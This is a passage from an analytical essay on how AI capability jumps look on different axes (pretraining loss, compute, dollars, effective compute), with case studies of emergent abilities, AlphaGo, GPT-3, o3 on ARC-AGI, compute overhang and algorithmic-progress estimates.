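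On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam) and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Their scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. On MMLU, where each question has four options, chance meant an accuracy of around 25%. The four tests share this threshold even though they differ in language, in prompting and in whether the model picks an answer or writes one. Du and colleagues guess that these tests are harder than the other eight. RACE, a reading test, has the same format as MMLU but supplies the passage that contains the answer, and its scores rose from the start.

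The threshold also stayed at the same loss when the vertical axis changed. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, and the curve still bent at the same point. They also tried the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the model's probabilities, where lower is better. It improved a little before the threshold, but they caution that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the task. For example, a model that picks one of four options at random with full certainty scores 1.5 on average, and it can halve that to 0.75 by giving each option 25%, without learning any answers.

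This is good evidence against the view that every threshold comes from the scoring, but weaker evidence for a jump. On the loss axis, scores stay flat until loss falls below 2.2 and then climb gradually, which is a trend break. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this experiment, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, which Du and colleagues held fixed.

### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

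Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The older definition, based on size, follows from theirs as a special case. When the number of training tokens is fixed, loss falls with model size according to a power law:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)ᵅ

Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to data. If an ability appears once loss drops below a threshold η, then models have it when

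N > N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

With made-up values of L∞ = 1.7 and α = 1/3, loss thresholds of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 correspond to models with 8N₀, about 37N₀ and 1,000N₀ parameters. The thresholds are equally spaced in loss, but going from 2.2 to 2.0 takes about 4.6 times as many parameters, while going from 2.0 to 1.8 takes 27 times as many. Whether a set of abilities looks bunched together or spread out therefore depends on whether the axis shows loss or parameters.

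The formula also shows why an ability has no fixed model size at which it appears. L∞ depends on how much text the models are trained on, and with too little text, L∞ lies above η and no model is large enough. The experiments include a milder case. Models with 6 billion parameters stayed close to chance on the four hard tests after up to 500 billion tokens, while another model of the same size, trained on 3 trillion tokens, passed the threshold. Parameter count doesn't separate these two cases, but compute does, at about 1.8 × 10²² and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

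Further training can also move the threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took models that scored at chance on a task and trained them on examples of it. Weaker models then began to score above chance, and more examples moved the threshold further. By fitting a curve to this shift, they could in some cases predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would score above chance without such training. So models on the flat part of the curve may already have part of an ability that ordinary prompting fails to bring out.

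### How abrupt skills add up to a smooth average

Eight of Du and colleagues' tests improved smoothly, but, as the *EdgeBench* results showed, a smooth average can hide abrupt progress on single tasks. Imagine a benchmark made up of 1,000 skills, each of which goes from 0% to 100% at one exact amount of compute. The average score at compute x is then the share of skills whose threshold lies below x:

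average score(x) = skills with a threshold below x ÷ all skills

Suppose 10% of the thresholds lie below x₀/9, half below x₀ and 90% below 9x₀, with the rest spread out to match. The average then follows the k = 1 curve of the previous section. Although every skill in the benchmark appears in a single jump, the average rises about as gradually as benchmark curves ever do. The width of that rise depends entirely on how far apart the thresholds are. If 400 of the skills instead depended on the same missing piece, the average would jump 40 points when a model acquired it.

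The bend in MMLU is more surprising than a bend in a narrow test would be, because MMLU averages over 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. For the average to stay at 25% until loss falls to 2.2, practically none of the subjects can have started to improve earlier. One possible reason is that the subjects share a prerequisite, perhaps the ability to match an answer to its letter. Du and colleagues' preferred explanation, difficulty, would require many subjects to become learnable at about the same time.

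Pretraining loss is also an average, over far more items. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the model's probability for those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on each of them falls by 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), but the overall loss falls by only 0.00022. A model could learn hundreds of such skills at once, and the loss curve would dip slightly. Smooth scaling laws are therefore compatible with abrupt learning of individual skills.

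Another possible axis is the number of steps within a single training run. Du and colleagues compare their thresholds to grokking, in which a network's score on new examples rises from chance to perfect, sometimes well after the network has overfitted its training examples. If the timing of such a gain varies by chance from run to run, averaging several runs makes a sudden gain look gradual, as averaging over skills does. A smooth curve against training steps is therefore evidence of how an individual skill develops only if it comes from one run and one skill.

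### Loss as an axis in 2026

Du and colleagues studied models that had been through pretraining and little else. Developers now follow pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which makes loss a harder axis to defend. OpenAI's chief scientist nonetheless defends it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes most other methods as ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. He also attached abilities to particular levels of OpenAI's published loss. The Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists them:

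| Loss on OpenAI's code | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | effective chain-of-thought reasoning, which later led to OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models |
| below 0.8 | major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| about 0.76 | solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (projected) | new abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

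The list is weaker evidence of thresholds than Du and colleagues' curves, because each entry records only the loss of a model in which people noticed an ability. An entry doesn't show at what loss the ability began or whether it arrived suddenly. The abilities were also matched to the losses afterwards. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The projection for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't name the abilities, so it would be hard to refute.

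The losses may not be comparable between models. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens raises the loss by 11% even if the model predicts the text equally well. A loss of 0.91 would become 1.01, a bigger change than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It isn't known whether this affected the published numbers, but if it did, they understate progress.

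A deeper difficulty is that text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki concedes, in 杨's account, that close to the floor a tiny fall in loss could bring a huge gain in intelligence. If loss above the floor follows a power law in compute and the floor is at 0.3, a fall from 0.78 to 0.70 takes 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute as an equal fall from 0.99 to 0.91. If the floor is at 0.6, it takes 2.6 times as many. A burst of new abilities between 0.78 and 0.70 might therefore look sudden on a loss axis only because that small fall takes a lot of compute.

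The most direct challenge to the loss axis came from Anthropic two weeks later. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the two often disagree. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives these figures:

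| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises 22 points while loss falls by 0.002. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, so comparing them gives some idea of the effect of lower loss alone. Between those two, the index rises 10 points while loss falls by 0.028. At that rate, a fall of 0.002 would add less than one point. Nearly all of o3's lead over GPT-4o must come from something that loss doesn't measure, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3, so loss doesn't rank these models by ability.

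Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap of the same kind, with almost equal losses and index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Their losses can't be compared with OpenAI's because each company measures loss on its own code, but the pattern is clear within each company. An index built from benchmarks may favour the tasks that developers use in reinforcement learning. If so, o3's lead would be smaller on other work, though it would have to shrink a great deal to disappear.

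Loss is still useful for comparing recent models. Anthropic's unreleased November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and also scores well above the company's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Raschka is struck by how well log-perplexity still tracks people's impressions of real-world performance. Pretraining and reinforcement learning could both contribute. In his list, Pachocki credits GPT-4's loss with making step-by-step reasoning effective, and reinforcement learning could then build on that. Wei and colleagues' finding that chain-of-thought prompting helped only large models fits this account. An ability would then become trainable at a certain loss, and how much of it a model shows would depend on later training. Developers could test this by giving the same reinforcement learning to pretrained models with different losses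 and seeing at what loss it starts to improve performance.

### Which sharpness goes away

Plotting ability against loss instead of parameters rules out the idea that models suddenly gain abilities by being large. Chinchilla's apparent head start disappears when the axis is compute, and Du and colleagues' models of different sizes become indistinguishable when it is loss. The bend at a loss of 2.2 remains. As long as loss falls smoothly with compute, a bend on one of these axes also appears on the other, though at a different value and with a different slope beyond it.

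For reasoning models, the loss axis makes progress look more sudden than it was. The line from GPT-4o through o1 to o3 is almost vertical because these models improved through reinforcement learning, which the axis leaves out. The S-curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning suggest that the same progress could look gradual if plotted against the compute used for that training. OpenAI would have to publish those compute figures before anyone could make the plot.

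## When is a jump in time really a jump in compute or spending?

For several famous jumps, outsiders know enough about the hardware or the bill to estimate how much of the jump came from a larger input. They can plot the performance of earlier systems against compute or cost and read off the score that this older curve gives at the new system's input. Anything the new system scored beyond that is leftover surprise, which the larger input doesn't explain. The surprise against the date then splits into two parts:

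y − y_trend = [f(x) − y_trend] + [y − f(x)]

Here y is the new system's score, y_trend is the score the trend over time predicted, x is the new system's compute or cost, and f is the older curve. The first bracket is the part of the surprise the input explains, and the second is the leftover. In the invented example, Model D scored 46 when the yearly trend predicted 29, a surprise of 17 points. The older curve against compute also gives 46, so the leftover is zero.

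In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) checked his predictions about programs that learn to play Atari games. On the usual scale, random play scores 0% and a professional game tester scores 100%. The best median score across games rose from about 150% in 2016 to 434% in 2017, but the 2017 system, Ape-X, used far more compute than earlier systems. The best 2017 result he knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%, so only about a quarter of the rise remains at comparable compute.

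New systems often use more compute than any earlier one, in which case the analyst has to extend the older curve beyond its data. Running the new system on less hardware avoids this problem, and DeepMind did so with AlphaGo.

### AlphaGo

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion at the board game Go, in all five formal games. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". A month later, Brundage argued in his essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that hardware explained much of the leap. He relied on Elo ratings from DeepMind's paper in *Nature*. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should win about three-quarters of their games.

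| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, two GPUs | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, eight GPUs | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, as it played Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |

The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was about 1,200 points stronger than Crazy Stone, but the version with one GPU (a chip suited to neural networks) was only about 250 points stronger. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo probably improved somewhat on earlier programs at equal hardware, though by much less than the 1,200-point gap. He added that the newest version of Zen, another strong program, might have matched the one-GPU AlphaGo.

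His conclusion depends heavily on using one GPU as the baseline, because adding a second raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 550 points. The part of the leap that hardware doesn't explain is about a fifth if one GPU is the fair comparison, and two-thirds if two are. Going from two GPUs to 176, with 25 times as many CPUs, added only about 400 points. Facebook's program darkfmcts3 is also evidence against a pure hardware explanation, because it ranked only as a strong amateur with 64 GPUs, although it had just 8 CPUs.

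The comparison also covers only the hardware that the programs used while playing. Even the one-GPU AlphaGo used networks that DeepMind had already trained, and the table doesn't include the compute for that training. Some of the improvement that remains when playing hardware is equal may therefore come from a larger training run.

People disagree about how surprising the date of the win was. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was among those who had thought such a win was about a decade away. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the ratings of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage considers one year off. The timing would have been little surprise to anyone using Yamashita's trend.

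*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on disagreements about AI safety, also argues that the jump seen with AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero is much less pronounced if "learning effort spent" replaces time on the horizontal axis. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky also expects people to find some smooth curve after the fact, but doubts that it will be the one with the most practical impact. This is a fair warning about searching for an axis afterwards, but it applies less to hardware, which was an obvious thing to measure beforehand.

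### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in May 2020. That is a 117-fold increase in 15 months, or about 45-fold a year. For comparison, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 117-fold increase would take just over two years.

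GPT-3 is an unusually clear case because OpenAI trained eight sizes of it on the same amount of text. The difference between the largest model and the 1.3-billion-parameter one, which is slightly smaller than GPT-2, is therefore almost entirely due to scale. Pretraining loss fell smoothly with model size, close to the power law OpenAI had already fitted to smaller models, so GPT-3's loss was almost no surprise. GPT-3 arrived early because OpenAI scaled up faster than usual.

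The arithmetic test in Wei and colleagues' survey gives the opposite result. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, so a curve fitted to models of GPT-2's size would have predicted about zero for the largest GPT-3 model too. That model's whole score would count as leftover surprise, although OpenAI had changed little except the scale. A large leftover may therefore mean that developers found a new method, or that the older curve covered only the flat part before a rise.

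### o3 and ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which a solver works out a transformation rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with more compute.

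| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts per task | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per task | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Plotted against date, this progress looks extremely sudden. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Language models had gained 5 points in four years, so the step from GPT-4o to the cheaper o3 run amounts to about 57 years of progress at that rate. The figure is so large mostly because earlier progress was so slow. AI Impacts treats cases where a measure first rises from zero separately, because the size of the jump then has no natural limit.

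o3's two results form a gentle slope when plotted against dollars per task. The larger run used about 172 times as much compute and scored 12 points more, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. If the slope stayed the same at lower budgets, o3 would still score about 60% at a thousandth of the cheaper run's cost. Spending per task therefore explains the last 12 points much better than the 71 points before them. ARC Prize also says that nobody could have reached these scores by giving GPT-4 more compute.

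But o3's training and its spending on each task worked together. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that when developers first turned ordinary models into reasoning models, most of the gain came from the models' new ability to benefit from longer thinking. If he is right, extra thinking would have done little for GPT-4o, and o3's training would have helped much less without it. The share of the jump credited to compute therefore depends on which change the analyst makes first. Compute explains almost none of the jump if GPT-4o gets o3's budget before the training changes, but more, perhaps most, if the training changes first and the budget then rises from GPT-4o's level to o3's.

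The size of the remaining jump also depends on which earlier systems the older curve includes. The near-zero line includes only OpenAI's language models. Simple brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier, and a large combination of cheap entries to a public contest reached 81% on another private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Even among OpenAI's models, o1 had already scored well above GPT-4o.

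OpenAI had also trained the preview model on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder. For people who could only use released models, the jump was smaller than the one reported in December.

By July 2026, the same performance had become very cheap. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a score of 89.0% for the Chinese developer's model, at 2 cents per task. That is about 1,300 times cheaper than o3's cheaper run and about 230,000 times cheaper than its larger run, which scored slightly lower than DeepSeek's model. The second figure exaggerates the progress, because o3's larger run made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle for a small gain. Developers have also had more time to prepare their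 models for such puzzles.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is compute that is available but not yet used for training. If a developer suddenly uses it, capability jumps when plotted against date but stays on the same curve when plotted against compute.

Suppose that available compute grows fivefold a year and all developers stop training larger models for two years. When they resume, they can train a model with 25 times as much compute as the last one. On a test where each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the score rises by 14 points in one release, after two years of no change. Without the pause, it would have risen by 7 points a year. On a plot of score against compute, the new model falls on the same line as earlier models, but farther than usual from the one before it.

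The size of this jump depends on whether companies keep buying chips during the pause. If they don't, and the only change is that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, as Forethought estimates, the same budget buys about twice as much after two years. The score then rises by only 3 points when training resumes. If researchers also improve their methods during the pause, the new model will score above the old curve, and the added compute will account for only part of the jump.

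A sudden investment also produces a jump over time, even without a pause before it. For example, DeepMind put 15 to 20 people and a large cluster into AlphaGo when most Go programs came from much smaller teams. GPT-3 may be another example. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, at about $10 million, including earlier experiments. Outside estimates put GPT-3's training cost at around $5 million to $12 million. Language models could jump in 2020 partly because nobody had yet spent as much on them as DeepMind had spent on Go.

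AI Impacts argues that opportunities to get much better performance cheaply by adding hardware should be rare, because developers would already be using a lot of hardware if it helped that much. A large jump would then require the opportunity itself to appear suddenly. The same reasoning applies to thresholds. If a gun became a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would be willing to pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but usefulness per dollar would rise much less. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since they were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously per dollar.

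Other technologies provide indirect evidence for this. AI Impacts had verified about five jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress when it wrote the page, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. We would expect more if unused resources often piled up and then came into use all at once. But the search was incomplete and covered jumps of every kind, so it doesn't show how often overhangs build up. AI Impacts also leaves out measures that nobody is trying to improve, and Go came close to being such a measure before about 2014.

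Chess had a different kind of overhang, in which the hardware could support stronger play than the software of the time achieved. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that modern Stockfish, running on an ordinary PC processor from 1994, reaches the rating of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. If someone had written Stockfish in 1994, chess performance would have jumped on both the time and compute axes, because the better software would have raised it without extra compute. Neural-network chess programs lose more of their strength on slow hardware, so the result doesn't carry over directly to modern AI.

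Large investments now face physical delays that AlphaGo and GPT-3 did not. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that renting up to about $30 million of chips takes almost no time, building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a $300 billion expansion that needs new chip factories takes four to five. Each tenfold increase adds about a year. Investors also tend to expand in steps and check the returns before they continue. A hundredfold jump from a few hundred thousand dollars could therefore happen within months, but one from several billion probably could not.

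The same analysis projected that compute growth would slow, and put OpenAI's at about 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Spending, at least, had not slowed by then, though both rates are far below a hundredfold jump.

Developers can still produce a jump by moving chips they already have into training. The 2025 analysis projected that this shift would keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. If a company's stock of compute grows 2.2-fold a year and its training runs grow fivefold, the share used for training more than doubles each year. A company that starts at 10% would reach 100% in under three years. If it instead made the whole shift in a single run, training compute would rise in one large jump rather than several smaller ones.

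Spending on the use of a model can jump even more easily. The larger o3 run cost an estimated $456,000 for 100 puzzles and took about 14 minutes per puzzle. OpenAI only had to decide to spend the money and didn't need a new data centre.

### Dollars as an input axis

An axis in dollars adds the price of hardware and people's willingness to pay:

compute = dollars spent × computation per dollar

Yearly growth in compute is the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in compute per dollar. During the 2010s, spending contributed far more. AI Impacts calculated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, assuming hardware took 4 to 12 years to become ten times cheaper. OpenAI also attributed the tenfold annual growth in training compute mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Hardware prices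 change gradually, but a company can suddenly decide to spend ten times as much, so such a decision is a likely cause when a jump disappears on a dollar axis.

The dollar axis can also mislead, because the same amount of money buys more every year. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a score that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, which explains only a small part of the decline. Better methods, smaller models and lower profit margins could also contribute.

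Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work by Epoch AI that found prices falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites a study that found the cost of a correct answer falling 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics benchmark MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, another mathematics benchmark.

A plot of score against cost can therefore be misleading if it mixes results from different years. A 2024 model and a 2026 model that each cost $1 per task would sit at the same point on the cost axis, but the 2026 model would probably score much higher. The plot would show a vertical jump at constant cost, even if progress had been gradual between those years. Drawing a separate curve for each year avoids this. If the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year, each year's curve is about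 1.1 orders of magnitude to the left of the previous one.

The same result can move along a dollar axis when its estimated cost is revised. OpenAI had not published a price for the o3 preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the prices of other models. According to Ord (2025), the estimate for the cheaper run rose from $20 per task to $200. ARC Prize later lowered it to $26, using the price of o3-pro.

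### Do log-cost plots flatter expensive progress?

o3 is a stronger example than o1 of the multiplying costs that Ord criticised in his essay for Forethought, because its costs are in dollars and the last gain was small. On a log axis, the step from $26 to $4,560 per task is a little over two tenfold steps, so it looks like a modest extension of the line. On an ordinary axis one metre long, the cheaper run would be 6 millimetres from the left edge and the larger run at the far right, with an almost flat line between them. Ord finds the same pattern within a single model. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his plot of scores on hard mathematics problems against the number of tokens the model writes is a straight line only because the token axis is logarithmic.

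The cost-per-task plots on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connect results from the same model at different levels of thinking. The lines usually flatten as thinking time increases. The plots only include systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so they are missing the most expensive results, where an extra dollar usually improves performance least.

Epoch AI replied to Ord that high costs don't last, because the cost of running models falls 5- to 10-fold a year, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a second-hand account. In April 2025 Ord had noted that the estimated price of o3's result had risen tenfold since people first told him this. But that rise came from a change in the assumed price list, and the 2-cent result of July 2026 shows that the high cost didn't last on ARC-AGI-1. The ability appeared suddenly in December 2024, but o3's first scores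 cost more than human labour, for which ARC Prize had paid about $5 per task. The same scores became far cheaper than human labour only later.

Ord's point about what a plot shows at a given moment still applies even though prices fall. In December 2024, o3's last 12 points took 172 times the compute, and a reader who saw only the log axis could easily miss that.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* offers another reply. It accepts that logarithmic returns probably limit the widespread use of costly models, but if there are thresholds, a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The essay leaves open whether such thresholds exist. Models have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and $100,000 would have been a low price for some of those solutions. When a problem only has to be solved once, it matters less that the next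 gain would cost ten times as much.

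## Can better algorithms be folded into a single axis of effective compute?

Better algorithms produce vertical gaps when scores are plotted against training compute or dollars, because a newer model scores higher than an older one that used the same amount of either. Effective compute combines compute and algorithms into one number by multiplying a model's training compute by a factor for algorithmic progress, which moves the newer model to the right. But the factor is hard to measure, and some ways of measuring it guarantee a smooth curve.

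### How to build the multiplier

To find the factor, an analyst works out how much compute an older method would have needed to match the newer one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the scaling curve for the company's 2025 methods, those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to equal the 2026 model. So:

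multiplier = 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

effective compute = 3 × 10²⁵ × 3.3 ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP, counted in 2025 methods

The company tripled its training compute, and its effective compute rose tenfold.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the multiplier more generally as a function f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches its performance with C/f(C). In the simplest case, f is constant. The new curve is then the old one shifted left on a log axis, and one multiplier describes the whole change.

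When developers adopt several improvements, multiplying the gains measured for each one can overstate their combined effect, so it is safer to measure the improvements together. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on small language models, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old baseline.

### How fast has the multiplier grown?

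The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical relation between performance, compute and date to hundreds of past models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year, and that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

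The fit assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date, which is false. One of the study's authors grants in an informal newsletter post for Epoch AI that this is a serious problem. According to a critique by Parker Whitfill, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho and colleagues took a different route in 2025, starting from the capability scores that they had derived from benchmarks. They assumed that

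capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of a model's methods. They estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes, which isolates the effect of compute. Whatever compute didn't explain went into b. For models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. With the average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

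The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

If compute helps less, better methods must have done more to produce the same progress. Each k comes from only four models, and Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 is so different. They also get a higher central estimate, about 9-fold a year, when they follow the models with the best methods at each date instead of the best scores.

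By the same figures, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would have happened with no growth in compute. Better methods therefore account for a little over half of the increase, though this split is rough.

In December 2026, Kaplan credited algorithms with a larger share of progress. According to 机器之心's account of his post, he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and that total training compute now tracks capability much less well than pretraining loss does. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all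 need it.

Anthropic knows its own training compute, which outsiders can only estimate, but its statement covers only most of its models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the totals include reinforcement learning, and a reply to it points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If they did, extra compute could have contributed to some of the year's most impressive advances.

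Epoch AI's newsletter post estimates the current rate of algorithmic progress at about 10-fold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Over two years, that interval becomes 4-fold to 2,500-fold. Two analysts could therefore defensibly place the same model at points on an effective-compute axis that differ by a factor of about 625.

### The multiplier depends on scale

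A single multiplier works only if a new method helps by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing transformers with LSTM (long short-term memory) networks. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer, which replaced it from 2017 onwards, can directly access all the earlier tokens in its context.

Transformers and LSTMs were trained at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these results gives the transformer an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, the extrapolated advantage is 352-fold, even with an early, less efficient recipe for training the transformer.

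This pattern appears whenever two methods have scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the loss (above its floor) falls as C⁻ᵖ with the old method and as C⁻ᑫ with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If p equals q, f is constant. With made-up exponents of 0.075 and 0.1, f grows as C^0.25, so the new method's advantage grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute, even if nobody invents anything new.

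Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. In logarithms, 88% of the gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the transformer. The other was DeepMind's correction with Chinchilla, when researchers realised they had been training models with too many parameters on too little text. Combined, the other changes Gundlach and colleagues measured gave only a 2.6-fold gain.

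The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the method used as the baseline. In a hypothetical series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at twice that of dense transformers. The models and their scores are the same in both comparisons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) objects that it is confusing to credit developers with new algorithmic progress when they have only scaled up an old invention.

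Davidson accepts that many methods help more at larger scales, but thinks that the effect on companies' own estimates is small. He guesses that they compare new methods with ones only a few months or a year old, and compute doesn't grow very much in that time. In his example, the 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient when the company tests them at the 2026 scale. If it held compute at 10²⁵ FLOP instead, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5. (He is interested in this because in some models of AI takeoff, software improves quickly while compute hardly grows.)

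His reply is convincing for a single year, if companies do measure progress this way. It doesn't work for the long historical series, where compute grew by many powers of ten after the transformer appeared. Small yearly differences also compound, so if a company repeated his two calculations for ten years with the same results, the multipliers would differ by a factor of about 18. He asks companies to publish both figures.

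The LSTM results come from very small models, and Epoch AI objects to extrapolating them over about five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap. Scale also can't explain all recent progress. If Claude models improved while their training compute stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, an old method whose returns grow with scale can explain only a limited part of the improvement.

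### Better data or better models?

If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI's post points out that the two designs are not that different, and its author suspects most of the improvement came from better training data.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They could not compare losses between models trained on different text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks.

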